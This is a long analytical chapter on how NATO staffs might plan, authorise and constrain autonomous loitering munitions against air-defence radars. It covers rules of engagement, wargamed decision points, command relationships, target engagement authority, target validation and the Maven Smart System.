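NATO's method for analysing centres of gravity produces some of the most important restraints. A centre of gravity is an actor's primary source of power, such as an armoured corps. The staff lists what the actor must be able to do, what that requires, and which of those requirements are vulnerable. In the example, the attacker's corps must hold the occupied districts, which requires protection from air attack, and its mobile radars are a vulnerable part of that protection.

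The staff then describes the condition in which it wants to leave the centre of gravity and the conditions it wants to avoid. It writes the desired condition into the objectives and the conditions to avoid into the rules of engagement and other limits. In NATO's example, the force must not reduce an opposing army's armour and artillery by more than 50%, because the region will need a stable balance after the war.

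A headquarters has to apply that rule by counting losses across the theatre, because a munition has no access to the army's original strength or to what other units have destroyed. The count will be uncertain. The staff would have to convert the percentage into a number of attacks for each mission, keep a running total, and stop launching before the total reached the limit. The restraint on early-warning radars is easier to convert, because the staff can leave those models off the target list and draw excluded zones around any it has located.

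A joint task force needs higher approval for its rules of engagement. It can forward provisional requests as soon as mission analysis shows that it needs additional rules, and it prepares a formal request while writing the plan. The request goes through SACEUR to the Council. NATO expects national responses to be fairly general at this stage, though some may contain caveats. AJP-5 leaves the detailed procedure for requesting, authorising and implementing the rules to MC 0362/2. Staffs outside NATO's system can use the Sanremo *Rules of Engagement Handbook*, which Cole, Drew and colleagues drafted as a common reference for any nation's training or operations.

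If planners only request permission to "attack air-defence radars", the people who approve the request will not learn the most important facts, which are that software will choose the individual radar and that the permission covers a hundred square kilometres for two hours. A useful request for the munitions includes the target models, the search limits and the human role after launch. It also explains what each limit is meant to prevent, so that the Council knows roughly what effect changing a limit would have.

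The staff should prepare for an answer that is narrower than the request. People can follow a changed rule once they receive and understand the order, but a munition keeps its old settings until someone changes them. The plan therefore needs a deadline for the answer that leaves time to reload and check the munitions, and a fallback if no answer arrives by then.

National caveats can have the same effect. The Estonian language portal Sõnaveeb defines a caveat as any national limitation that prevents NATO commanders from using forces fully in line with the approved operation plan. For example, the country that owns the munitions might require its own operator to approve every attack. That would make the munitions semi-autonomous weapons for this mission, and the staff would have to check whether one operator could handle several sightings at once. NATO wants multinational forces to operate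 under the same rules whenever possible, but planners cannot assume they will.

In US practice, some mission limits may appear outside the plan, in warning orders and execute orders, according to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a reference for American military lawyers. The handbook adds that commanders may issue rules that reinforce the law of armed conflict, such as a ban on destroying religious or cultural property. A munition that searches for radars would need that ban as a set of coordinates, because its software has no category for such property.

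### Developing courses of action

The planning group first identifies at least the enemy's most likely and most dangerous options. In the example, the enemy will most likely switch off its radars and move them once it detects the munitions. Its most dangerous option is to turn on decoy transmitters across the area and park the real radars beside houses in the town.

The group then drafts its own options. One is to launch all twelve munitions with permission to attack. Another is to use the munitions only for searching and have an operator approve each attack. A third is to send crewed aircraft with anti-radar missiles shortly before 06:00. NATO requires each option to pass five tests:

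- **Feasibility:** time, space and resources allow it.
- **Acceptability:** the likely gains justify the costs, including casualties and collateral effects.
- **Completeness and compliance:** it answers who, what, when, where, why and, in outline, how, and it follows doctrine.
- **Exclusivity:** it differs enough from the other options to allow a real comparison.
- **Suitability:** it accomplishes the mission and follows the commander's guidance.

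The completeness test is useful for an autonomous weapon because its "who" has to be a person or a unit. "The munitions engage the radars" does not specify who launches them, who watches the feed or who can stop them. Exclusivity prevents a staff from offering three versions of the same autonomous search, which would leave the commander no real choice about whether to use autonomy.

The group can only now estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk. The risk of attacking a friendly radar is more serious in the first option than in the second, where an operator might recognise the unit or check its position before approving the attack. But the operator would need time to do this, and some enemy radars would escape in the meantime.

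### Testing the plan's timing in a wargame

The staff next examines each option in detail, usually with a synchronisation matrix that shows what every part of the force does at each stage. If time allows, it also wargames the options. NATO describes a wargame as a representation of conflict in a safe-to-fail environment, where people make decisions and deal with the consequences. Each cycle has an action, a reaction and a counteraction. The specialists then assess the result, a referee settles the conclusions, and scribes record the changes to the plan.

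One purpose is to find and test decision points. A decision point is a time or place where planners expect the commander will have to make a particular choice. NATO's decision support matrix links each decision point to the information the commander needs about enemy and friendly forces, and staffs can add the earliest and latest times for the choice. In the first draft of the example, intelligence expects four radars in the area, so the planners place a decision point after the fourth attack. The air component commander will then decide whether the other munitions should continue.

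The enemy player turns on every radar and decoy at 04:20. Twelve munitions spread evenly over 100 square kilometres cover about 8.3 square kilometres each, a square with sides of roughly 2.9 km. At 100 km/h, a munition can cross that square from corner to corner in about two and a half minutes. If the operator takes one minute to confirm the attacks, the report takes two minutes to reach the commander, the decision takes two and the order back takes one, the whole process takes six minutes. Every munition with a matching signal and image in its square could have attacked by then, so the decision point in the plan would come too late to stop them.

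A decision point only works if reporting, deciding and sending the order together take less time than the weapon needs for its next irreversible action. Making further attacks depend on a positive order is more reliable than speeding up communications, which might save the staff a minute or two. In the revised plan, only four munitions are armed at launch, and the others search and report. After the first four attacks, the operator can arm four more if the air component commander orders it. If the data link fails, the unarmed munitions remain unarmed.

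This slows the force somewhat. An armed munition may have to fly up to 14 km, or about eight and a half minutes, to reach a radar that an unarmed one has found in the opposite corner. Some radar crews can pack up and leave in that time. The staff can play the cycle again to see whether enough radars would survive to endanger the aircraft.

NATO offers three ways to organise the game: by phases of the operation, by the decisive conditions the force wants to create, or by parts of the operating area. It warns that playing by phases can distract the staff with tactical discussions. That warning makes sense for a campaign that lasts weeks, but for a weapon that can attack several objects within minutes, the tactical detail is where the plan fails. The staff can play the two-hour search minute by minute in a separate game and keep the main game at the operational level.

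The person who plays the munitions should receive only the data their sensors would collect and apply only the criteria loaded into them. Otherwise, an experienced officer will correct the software's mistakes without noticing, for example by ignoring a decoy that the real munition would attack. Even then, the game can show the consequences of an assumed error rate but cannot establish that rate. NATO similarly notes that any model's results depend on the quality of the initial factors, and cautions that a wargame neither validates nor invalidates a course of action.

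### Comparison and the commander's decision

The staff compares the options by their advantages, disadvantages, risks, performance against the enemy's likely and dangerous options, and fit with the commander's selection criteria. NATO lets the commander choose the method, from free text to numerical scores, as long as the staff applies the same criteria and weights to every option.

Those weights can determine the choice before anyone examines the munitions. If speed and aircrew safety count for most, an autonomous search will probably score well even if it carries a small chance of a very serious mistake. Adding the scores can hide that chance. The staff should show the commander the worst plausible result of each option separately, along with the evidence for its estimate of the software's error rate.

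The commander may accept an option, modify it, merge several or order a new one, and should explain the decision, including the risks accepted. For the munitions, the commander has to distinguish between kinds of error, because an operator who reads only "moderate risk accepted" would not know which errors are tolerable. For example, the commander might accept that two radars survive and that decoys waste three munitions, but refuse any attack inside the town.

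### The example's limits as plan entries

After the decision, the group writes a concept of operations, which explains what the commander intends and how the force will carry it out. Once the higher commander approves the concept, the group develops it into the more detailed operation plan. The group also sends up the request for rules of engagement, its proposed target sets and a list of the forces it needs. It can start the detailed plan before the concept is approved but cannot finish it until then.

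The entries for the munitions might look like this:

| Limit | Plan entry | Who may loosen it | Who may tighten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Two listed models of vehicle-mounted radar that guide air-defence missiles; both the signal and the camera image must match | Joint task force commander, within the target sets and rules the Council approved | Air component commander |
| Area | The 10 km by 10 km square, minus the excluded zones | Joint task force commander | Air component commander |
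| Time | 04:00 to 06:00; no dive begins after 05:50, so that the airspace is clear for the aircraft | Joint task force commander | Air component commander |
| Number of engagements | Eight at most: four munitions armed at launch and four more on the air component commander's order; the last four only search, or replace munitions that fail | Joint task force commander | Air component commander |
| Excluded objects | Early-warning radars; the civil airfield's radar; friendly radars, which the defending army withdraws by 03:00; everything in a 2 km by 2 km zone over the town | The Council for early-warning radars; the joint task force commander for the town zone; nobody for the airfield radar while it is a civilian object, or for friendly radars | Air component commander |
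| Conditions for recall | Friendly forces enter the area; a munition hits an object that is not on the list; the operator sees civilians gathering near a likely target; the aircraft no longer need to cross | Joint task force commander | Air component commander may add conditions; the operator may recall the munitions at any time |

These powers cover changes to the limits, not approval of the attack. In the last two columns, loosening a limit needs approval from the level of command that set it, because loosening may expose civilians or allied troops to a danger the higher commander never considered. People closer to the attack can tighten a limit without asking. Tightening is usually safer, but it can leave the aircraft facing more radars, so whoever does it has to inform the air component at once.

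The plan should also record which entries the operator can change after launch. Suppose the operator can use the data link to shorten the search or shrink the area, but not to change the target models. If a friendly radar of a listed model then enters the area, the only safe responses are to exclude its location from the area or recall the munitions.

An exclusion by location is usually more reliable than an exclusion by type, because it depends on the munition having an accurate position rather than on its ability to recognise the object. This does not hold if the enemy jams or falsifies satellite navigation, so the staff should program the munitions to break off if they lose a trustworthy position. The size of the zone over the town depends on the estimate of civilian harm, so the 2 km figure is provisional.

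### Intent that software cannot apply

A commander's intent describes the purpose of an operation and what the force should achieve, in terms subordinates can use when circumstances change. NATO also requires it to contain a clear statement on protecting civilians. In the example, the intent might be to "suppress the air defences that threaten the crossing, with no more destruction than necessary". A squadron commander could act on this, but no sensor reading on the munitions corresponds to "threaten" or "necessary".

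The staff has to replace those words with things that the munitions can detect. "Air defences that threaten the crossing" becomes two radar models inside a square between two times. These criteria only approximate the commander's intent, and they can still permit attacks after it has been met. At 04:40 the enemy crews switch off their radars, hitch them to trucks and withdraw along the road past the town. The aircraft can now cross, so the intent is met. If the staff had loosened the target criteria to require only a camera image, the munitions would keep attacking the retreating vehicles for more than an hour without breaking any programmed limit.

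A human subordinate would have a reason to stop. NATO notes in its doctrine on exploiting success that a force may have to let a fleeing enemy escape to protect a population or preserve an operational objective. That choice requires understanding why the higher commander ordered the attack. The plan can preserve part of that understanding by requiring both a signal and an image, so that a radar that is switched off no longer qualifies as a target. It can preserve more by requiring the operator to recall the munitions when the crossing appears safe.

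The enemy can also build decoys that meet the detectable criteria. A decoy vehicle with the right shape and the right signal satisfies the target entry, although it threatens nobody. Adding a feature to make the criteria more precise reduces such mistakes only if the enemy cannot easily reproduce that feature.

Before the unit loads the settings, a planner can go through the plan phrase by phrase and ask which measurement would show that each condition is met. The planner can name one for "two listed radar models", but not for "hostile activity", "near civilians" or "if militarily necessary" unless someone defines them further. For each phrase without a measurement, the staff can choose a measurable substitute, change the area or time to avoid the problem, or assign the judgement to a named person who will have the information and a working way to intervene. If none of these is possible,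 the staff has a reason to choose another course of action.

### How tight the limits should be

Tight limits make it easier to foresee what a weapon will do. A mobile radar travelling at 40 km/h crosses the 10 km square in fifteen minutes, and in two hours a vehicle can arrive from 80 km away. A commander who has the area surveyed at 03:30 therefore knows little about what the munitions may encounter at 05:30. A one-hour search of a 5 km by 5 km square would cover a quarter of the area for half the time, or one eighth of the original 200 square-kilometre-hours. If civilian traffic is spread evenly, the munitions' exposure to it also falls to about one eighth.

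But if the radars are also spread evenly, shrinking the search area reduces the chance of finding them just as much. It does not make the software better at distinguishing a radar from a truck. A smaller area improves the balance between finding radars and endangering civilians only when the staff has reason to expect radars there or knows that fewer civilians are there. Otherwise, the staff may need several small searches to achieve the same effect, and the main gain is the chance to look again between them. That pause can still be valuable, because someone must decide on each new launch with newer information.

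The case for loose limits rests on mission command, NATO's practice of centralised intent and decentralised execution. NATO expects this practice to let a force take calculated risks and adapt faster than its opponents. If every change to a search area has to go back to the joint task force, the enemy can protect a radar by moving it one kilometre beyond the boundary. Limits that are too tight may also lead the air component to choose a worse alternative, such as sending crews through the missile defences or shelling a large area with artillery.

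Mission command, however, gives subordinates freedom because they understand the purpose of an order and can adapt their actions to it. Widening the munitions' search area exposes more objects to attack but does not give the munitions that understanding. Mission command protects the initiative of the air component commander and the operator, and a plan can give them more freedom without giving it to the munitions.

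For example, the joint task force commander could approve a district of 40 km by 40 km and let the air component commander choose any 10 km by 10 km square within it on the night, subject to the same exclusions and a fresh check for civilians and friendly units. The component could then follow the radars without asking the higher headquarters for new approval, and each launch would still be limited to one square. The joint task force's lawyers and intelligence staff would see fewer of the squares beforehand, so the component would need enough staff of its own to check them.

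This arrangement is less attractive when communications are poor and the enemy moves quickly, because the component may not be able to launch a new search in time. In those conditions, a wider search by the munitions is easier to justify over open sea or empty desert than near a town.

Commanders will also be under pressure to remove checks. NATO's guidance for multi-domain operations tells them to resolve, as quickly as possible, any process steps or feedback loops that slow planning. Some steps only cause delay, but the pause after the first four attacks is there so that the air component commander can make a decision. If the planner writes the reason beside each limit, an officer asked at 04:30 to arm all the munitions can see what the pause is for before removing it.

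## Deciding who commands the system and who may approve an attack

In the loitering-munition example, the joint task force commander may loosen most of the plan's limits, and the air component commander may tighten them. But the munitions belong to an ally, so neither commander has any authority over them until the ally transfers some. Even then, the authority to give the unit a task does not include permission to attack. NATO separates degrees of authority, which determine what a commander may do with a unit, from target engagement authority, which determines who may approve an attack.

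### What an ally hands over

A nation that contributes a unit transfers authority over it to SACEUR, on conditions such as function, time and place. SACEUR then delegates authority to commanders further down. In its doctrine on the conduct of operations, NATO distinguishes a transfer, which moves authority from one chain of command to another, from a delegation, which passes it from a commander to a subordinate in the same chain. Nobody can delegate more authority than they received, and whoever delegates it can change the conditions later. The nation keeps full command of its personnel throughout, including discipline, and the NATO commander may have little influence over the unit's maintenance and supply.

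The table describes the four main degrees of authority in plain words. The last column is an inference about how they apply to the munition unit, because NATO does not discuss such units.

| Degree of authority | What it lets a commander do | With an ally's munition unit |
|---|---|---|
| Operational command | Assign missions, reassign forces and use them throughout the area of operations | Move the unit to another part of the theatre, or split it between two bases |
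| Operational control | Direct forces for specific missions within the strategic plan the Council approved, normally without breaking up the unit | Order the search, but not separate the munitions from the operators who came with them |
| Tactical command | Give forces tasks within a mission that a higher authority has set | Assign the search area and the hours |
| Tactical control | Direct movements in detail, usually locally | Hold the munitions west of a road until a helicopter has passed |

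SACEUR usually holds operational command. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026), the air component commander has operational control of the forces assigned to the component and tactical command of others that nations make available for tasking. NATO keeps units intact under operational control for practical reasons such as supply. This also keeps the munitions with the operators who can recall them.

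None of the four degrees covers software. The owning nation could treat a new recognition model as maintenance and install it without asking anyone in the NATO chain. The conditions of transfer should therefore state who may change the software and whom they must tell first.

Commanders of equal standing can also work together as supported and supporting commanders. A common superior sets up the relationship and specifies its purpose, area, means and duration. The supported commander is mainly responsible for the task, describes the effect needed and gives general direction for the support. The supporting commander has wide latitude over forces and tactics.

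Suppose the aircraft that cross the district at 06:00 carry soldiers, so the joint task force commander makes the land component the supported command. The land commander can ask for the radars to be silent by 06:00, and the air component commander can respond with munitions, jamming or crewed aircraft. "General direction" does not obviously include ordering the munitions to search for longer, but a land commander could easily think it does. If the two disagree, their superior decides, but the decision may take longer than the munitions can stay in the air.

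### How permission to attack moves up and down

NATO lists the holders of target engagement authority in Annex II of the operation plan. The joint task force commander advises SHAPE on the right levels for this authority and, if authorised, delegates it to component commanders, who may delegate it further where the plan permits.

Before delegating, a commander considers the target set, the risk, the weapon and the expected civilian harm. The Council authorises a level of collateral damage for each operation. SACEUR can keep part of that authority and pass on the rest, and the joint task force commander can give the component commanders a lower level. If the expected collateral damage from an attack exceeds a commander's level, the decision goes up to someone with enough authority. Even when it is below that level, the commander must decide whether the harm would be excessive in that particular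 case.

These factors can conflict. In the sample table for urgent targets, the component commander may approve an attack on a high-threat missile system even though the table rates the risk to friendly forces as high. A note to the table suggests that the joint task force might keep decisions about risks that high for itself. The exception is probably meant to save time, because such a missile system can disrupt all the other flights planned for that day. The component commander may also approve action against a hostile military leader, but not against a political one.

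NATO wants the authority to approve an attack held at the lowest practical level, so that forces can strike before a target disappears. In close air support, a commander may delegate this authority to a forward air controller, who clears an aircraft to release its weapons in a specific engagement. The commander whom the aircraft is supporting remains responsible for the weapons.

Decision-support software can change who approves an attack without anyone intending it. Suppose a component commander may approve attacks with up to two expected civilian deaths, and the joint task force commander up to ten. If the software estimates two deaths where a careful analyst would estimate five, the case never reaches the joint task force commander.

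An autonomous weapon can carry out several engagements under one approval, so the expected harm adds up. If the ceiling of two expected civilian casualties applies to each engagement, a mission with eight permitted engagements could have sixteen expected casualties without exceeding it. A commander who approves the attacks one by one can see the total grow and stop, but one who approves the whole mission in advance also needs to set a ceiling for the mission's total.

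### Targets that need a higher review

A sensitive target is one that needs review and approval at NATO's strategic level, at national level or at both. The Council can direct SACEUR to identify such targets early, and the staff places the validated ones on the restricted target list. If the joint task force wants to attack one, NATO sends the request through these steps:

1. SHAPE convenes a Strategic Targeting Board, which returns the nomination for more work or sends it on.
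2. A Target Clearance Board presents the nomination to SACEUR.
3. SACEUR approves the attack, rejects it or passes it to the Council.

The same boards handle requests to attack outside the approved target sets or to remove something from the no-strike list. Only the authority that imposed a restriction can lift it.

Nations may run their own reviews, including of targets that NATO does not consider sensitive. NATO asks them to announce these reviews well in advance so that the staff can allow time for them. A national representative at the headquarters can approve some attacks and refers the rest to their capital. The 2026 air doctrine still mentions this person's nickname, "red card holder", which NATO removed from its targeting doctrine in 2021.

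Once a munition recognizes a radar, it dives before any board could meet. If a sensitive target might be in the search area, someone therefore has to decide about it before launch. The staff can seek approval in advance, leave that type of target off the target list, or exclude the place where it might be. Similarly, the national representative cannot tell the capital which radar the munition will hit, so the capital has to clear the whole target description.

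### Why the authority stays with a person

In its definitions, NATO assumes that a person holds target engagement authority. The authority starts with a commander, whom NATO defines as an individual with a mandate from the Alliance to achieve a mission. NATO calls command an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" that involves personal responsibility and accountability. A commander may delegate the authority, and in close air support it may even go to a forward air controller who commands nobody. The subordinate remains responsible to the superior for the task, and a munition cannot bear that responsibility.

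A superior who delegates to a squadron commander can question the officer about an attack, correct a misunderstanding or relieve them of command. The squadron commander can also refuse a clearly unlawful order. With a munition, the superior can change the settings or withdraw it from use, but to learn why it attacked something, they have to find the people who built it, configured it and sent it out. These differences are a better reason to reserve command for people than definitions alone, which NATO could rewrite.

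NATO accepts that weapons may operate in automatic modes. Under its air doctrine, forces will apply appropriate levels of judgement and care, "appropriate human-machine interaction" and clear human responsibility when they operate weapons that use AI. Neither the doctrine nor the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines "appropriate". The policy is consistent with the definitions if a weapon can select a target without holding the authority for that selection. For example, a munition may pick which radar to attack, but the commander who approved the mission has authorised that choice in advance. This reasoning holds only if the approval covered the radar that the munition attacked.

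### What the commander approves

Ordinarily, the commander approves a planned attack on a specific object, such as a radar at known coordinates. This isn't possible when the munition has yet to find the radar. A usable approval then specifies the class of target, the area and the time, and caps the number of attacks. Approving only a class, such as all radars of the two listed models, would also permit an attack on a radar 200 km away, and approving only an area and a time would permit an attack on a bus that happened to be there.

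NATO already has target selection standards, which help to describe the class of targets. They set criteria for future targets, such as minimum size, whether the target is moving, the permitted error in its location and how recent the detection must be. Staffs use them to specify how good a detection has to be, so the standards can make an approval more precise but cannot replace it.

On-call targets are a weak precedent for approving an attack before anyone has located the target. The staff knows which target it is waiting for, and it normally uses dynamic targeting for the attack itself, so a person gives final approval once sensors have found the target.

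This kind of approval covers every attack that fits the description, so the commander who gives it needs enough authority for the most restricted of them. Suppose the air component commander may approve attacks on these radars up to a certain level of expected civilian harm. An attack on a radar in open farmland falls within that level, but an attack on one beside the houses just outside the excluded town zone may not. The air component commander therefore cannot approve the mission for the whole square, even though most of it is farmland. Either the joint task force commander approves the mission, or the staff enlarges the excluded zone until every remaining attack is within the air component commander's authority.

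### Whose reading a shared system applies

Allies do not agree on what a target is. For NATO, it can be an area, an object or a person. The United States requires an entity or object that "performs a function for the threat". Under NATO's wording, a careless staff could enter the 10 km square itself as the target and treat anything the munitions hit inside it as approved. The US wording makes this harder, because an empty field performs no function for the enemy. Germany's reservation would widen the definition by keeping the previous edition's view that targets can come from any actor covered by the commander's plan, not only from the adversary.

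The disagreement about how to treat doubt over whether a target is civilian affects attacks more directly. NATO tells staffs to presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States rejected this in 2021, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that applying one might demand more certainty than combat allows. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the US position closer to NATO's, but allies can still disagree about how much information is enough to override the presumption.

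There is little doubt that a radar that guides missiles is a military target, but a great deal of doubt about a civilian lorry that may be carrying ammunition. Suppose the software estimates a 70% likelihood that the lorry is military. One ally might consider that enough to attack, while another would still presume the lorry was civilian. If analysts can see what the software detected and how certain it is, each nation's approver can apply their own rule. If they see only the label "military", whoever set the threshold has applied one rule for everyone. This problem always arises with an autonomous weapon, because someone must set the threshold before launch.

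NATO's targeting doctrine does not explain how to choose between national readings in shared software. It allows targeting guidance to be stricter than the law but never more permissive, and nations can add their own restrictions. The safest setting is therefore the strictest reading among the allies involved, although the force will then forgo some lawful targets. An ally that finds this too restrictive can run its own system under its own rules, as the United States reserved the right to do. Britain states a similar preference in its edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), where the UK's additions take precedence if terms or processes differ.

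### The comparison with cyber operations

Allies keep control of their offensive cyber capabilities even during NATO operations, because they do not want to share how these weapons work. The NATO commander requests an effect, and the nation decides whether and how to produce it. NATO staff may see little of how the nation developed the target, although the nation must supply enough information for a legal review. Cyber attacks may need approval at a higher level than other attacks, and NATO may have no engagement authority over them.

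A nation could offer its munitions on the same terms. NATO would ask for the radars to be silent at 06:00, and the nation would choose the settings, approve the attack and launch the munitions. This would keep the software secret and make clear whose reading of the law applied. But the munitions would share airspace with allied aircraft and fly over allied soldiers, so NATO would still need to know where they were and have a quick way to get them recalled.

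The arrangement also affects who is responsible. NATO expects its commander to consider the collateral damage from a cyber operation if the commander has "effective operational control" over the effect. By the same reasoning, a commander who only asks for radars to be silenced leaves most of the judgement to the nation. A commander who also sets where and when the munitions operate shares control and should expect to share responsibility.

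### Approvals from launch to recall

In the example, the owning nation has transferred the munitions to NATO in the ordinary way. The occupied district belongs to a member state, and NATO needs a host nation's consent for targeting on its territory. The approvals could look like this:

| Decision | Who approves | Who else must agree | If no answer arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, with four munitions armed | Air component commander, who holds target engagement authority for these radars | Owning nation; host nation | The unit does not launch |
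| Arming four more | Air component commander | Nobody, if both nations accepted up to eight attacks | The munitions stay unarmed |
| Extension of the attack period beyond 05:50 | Joint task force commander | Both nations, if their consent covered only the original period | No dive begins after 05:50 |
| Change of area | Air component commander to shrink it; joint task force commander to enlarge or move it | Both nations, for any new ground | The old boundary stands |
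| Recall | Operator, or any commander above the operator | Nobody | The operator decides alone |

The last column is more important for these munitions than for crewed aircraft. A pilot who needs clearance and hears nothing does not attack, but an armed munition needs no further clearance and continues when nobody answers.

For example, an allied patrol enters the square at 05:35 to guide the aircraft, which meets one of the plan's conditions for recall. The land headquarters assumes that the air component will recall the munitions because it launched them. The air component assumes that the land headquarters, as the supported command, will say when to recall them, so nobody tells the operator. To prevent this, the order that sets up the supporting relationship should name the person who must recall the munitions and require the patrol to report to the operator before it enters the square.

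An operator can also receive orders from too many headquarters. NATO warns that real-time communication makes it easier for commanders to micromanage their subordinates. If three headquarters are watching video from the munitions, a general's remark about a vehicle can sound like an order to attack it. The operator should accept an order to arm munitions from only one headquarters, but an order to stop from any of them.

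Changing a software setting can also change what a commander's approval allows without any commander knowing. The plan requires both the radar signal and the camera image to match. Suppose the commander approved the munitions with the software set to require the two matches within ten seconds of each other. The unit's technicians then extend the interval to five minutes because they find that crews switch off their radars too quickly. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h covers about 110 metres in ten seconds but more than 3 km in five minutes. A munition could now combine the signal from a real radar with the image of a similar vehicle that drove into view later.

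The plan's wording has not changed, and the technicians may regard the new setting as routine maintenance. In effect, they have loosened the target criteria, which only the joint task force commander may do. The approval should record the software version and every setting that affects what counts as a match, and it should lapse if any of these changes. Before launch, the unit can compare the loaded settings with that record and refer any difference to the commander who gave the approval.

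## Developing and validating targets that software proposes

A commander who approves an attack relies on the staff's description of the target. Suppose software that scans satellite images flags a former grain warehouse beside a railway in the occupied district of the radar example. It has detected four long lorries there and labelled them as transporters for air-defence missiles. If the label is correct, the attacker may be reloading its missile batteries from this building. NATO calls this step target discovery. The staff still has to establish what the building is, whether an attack on it would help, and whether the law allows one.

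### From a detection to a candidate

SHAPE maintains an integrated database of every entity in NATO's area of intelligence interest, including hospitals and power stations. NATO draws both potential targets and no-strike entries from it, so an error in one record can put a building on the wrong list.

Analysts develop an entity in stages. In basic target development, they record its identification, location, function, significance and description. Software can read the warehouse's location and appearance from the image. Its function is harder to determine, because lorries beside a warehouse could belong to a depot, a repair shop or a unit that stopped for the night. To judge its significance, an analyst has to know how the attacker supplies its batteries.

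In intermediate development, analysts assess what the enemy's system would lose and how the enemy would make up for the loss. If each battery already holds enough missiles for two days, destroying the warehouse at 04:00 would not protect the aircraft that cross at 06:00, though it might help flights later in the week. The software can therefore identify the warehouse correctly even when attacking it would not help the mission. NATO leaves this stage to the commander's discretion when the target is a military unit, so a column of vehicles, which image software finds fairly easily, may reach validation with less analysis than a building.

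The intelligence staff then arranges quality control, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence, at least one command level above the joint task force. Specialists elsewhere in the intelligence community help reach a consensus on the target's function. Their distance from the original search is useful because people who were not looking for a depot have less reason to conclude that they see one. But the number of specialists is limited, so software that speeds up the earlier stages lengthens the queue of targets awaiting their review.

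NATO's doctrine is inconsistent about the candidate target list. In one passage, an entity joins the list only after intermediate development and quality control, but the formal definition also includes entities still in development. The difference hardly mattered when analysts wrote every entry by hand. A staff using software that can submit hundreds of entries overnight should choose the stricter version, because otherwise the board will receive raw detections.

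### What the board decides, and the lists that follow

Quality control covers the intelligence, while validation covers the decision to treat the entity as a target. The operations staff leads validation. Together with intelligence and legal staff, it supports the commander or delegate who chairs the Target Validation Board. NATO also involves a gender adviser, whose analysis might show, for example, that women and children use the path past the warehouse at certain hours. The United States recorded a reservation against requiring that review.

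For positive identification, the board needs reasonable certainty about a target's function and location. NATO accepts many kinds of evidence, including visual recognition, electronic emissions, identification-friend-or-foe signals and, for people, biometric data. For the warehouse, the board can ask how the staff knows that missiles are inside now and how it knows that the coordinates belong to this building. A sharp satellite image may answer only the second question.

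A lawful attack can still be a mistake. According to War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether a force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser consider whether it should. The article gives the example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks. No sensor would detect those talks, and the officials who know about them may not be allowed to enter them in a targeting database, so someone on the targeting board needs a way to ask those officials.

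NATO sets the steps below but does not prescribe what a screen should display, so the last column is a proposal.

| Step | What a person has to judge | What that person should see |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Is the label correct? | The original image, its date, and the next most likely labels |
| Basic development | Who uses the object, and for what? | Each piece of evidence for its function, with source and date |
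| Intermediate development | What would the enemy lose, and for how long? | An analysis of the whole enemy system, including its reserves |
| Quality control | Do other specialists reach the same conclusion? | The evidence first, and the software's conclusion afterwards |
| Validation | Would an attack serve the objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement? | Evidence for and against, nearby protected sites, and disagreements among the staff |
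| Advanced development | Are the coordinates and predicted effects accurate enough? | How the staff measured them, and the margin of error |
| Prioritisation | Which validated targets matter most now? | The reason for each rank, and the targets just below the cut |

Once the board has validated the warehouse, the staff places it on the joint target list or, if special limits apply, on the restricted target list. A restricted target remains a valid military target. A restriction has to specify what it limits, how long it lasts and who may lift it. For example, the board might forbid an attack while passenger trains are using the railway.

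Advanced development covers coordinates, weapons and civilian harm. One passage of AJP-3.9 delays it until a crisis is declared, but another includes it in peacetime preparation. Components and nations then nominate validated targets to the Joint Targeting Coordination Board, which reviews the draft joint prioritised target list.

The no-strike list records protection that mostly exists whether or not anyone has listed the object. NATO and the United States disagree about when a listed building loses that protection. NATO's text requires the building's original function to have stopped, so a hospital that houses a command post stays protected while it still treats patients. The United States objects that an enemy could then shield a command post by putting it in a working hospital. Software that cleared the "protected" flag whenever it detected military vehicles would settle this dispute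 without anyone noticing. Only a named, authorized person should be able to clear the flag.

### What the Maven Smart System does at these steps

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, a programme begun in 2017 to bring AI to military users. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the system's functions, drawing on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents.

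Maven first combines data. In 2024, US Central Command's installation drew on 179 sources, including imagery, radar and intercepted signals, and displayed the data on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. His estimate, made from memory, suggests that most of the time saved could come from gathering. If Maven removed all the gathering and analysts spent as long as before analysing each case, they could handle about 33 times as many cases.

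Computer-vision models then search live drone video and satellite feeds for objects. Maven draws a yellow box around each suspected target, and a user can confirm or correct the label. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let analysts query the data in ordinary language. A former Maven technology chief said these models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Such a model is useful for finding documents about the warehouse, but a fluent summary can hide that the documents all repeat one report. The analyst should be able to open the original documents from the summary.

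Maven also pairs targets with weapons. A user selects a detection, and an algorithm ranks the available strike assets. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staffs had previously needed eight or nine systems for this.

Some of the delay between those systems gave people a chance to object. NATO places quality control and validation between a detection and the choice of a weapon, but on a single screen those two steps may be a few clicks apart. A staff could configure the system to allow weapon pairing only for validated targets, with a separate, recorded route for urgent ones. Maven appears capable of this because it can already restrict data and functions by user role and route requests through the chain of command.

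Any ranking also depends on what the software measures. Sorting detections by confidence puts the objects that are easiest to recognise first, while sorting by time to strike favours the nearest ones. Neither order reflects how much the commander's objectives depend on a target, so a staff that works from the top of the list may never reach the most important one.

### NATO's own version

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, only six months after outlining the requirement, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). NCIA, the Alliance's communications and information agency, lists intelligence fusion, targeting, planning and faster decisions among the system's uses. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that NATO did not disclose the price. That August, the Joint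 Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO exercises, trained selected staff to use the system.

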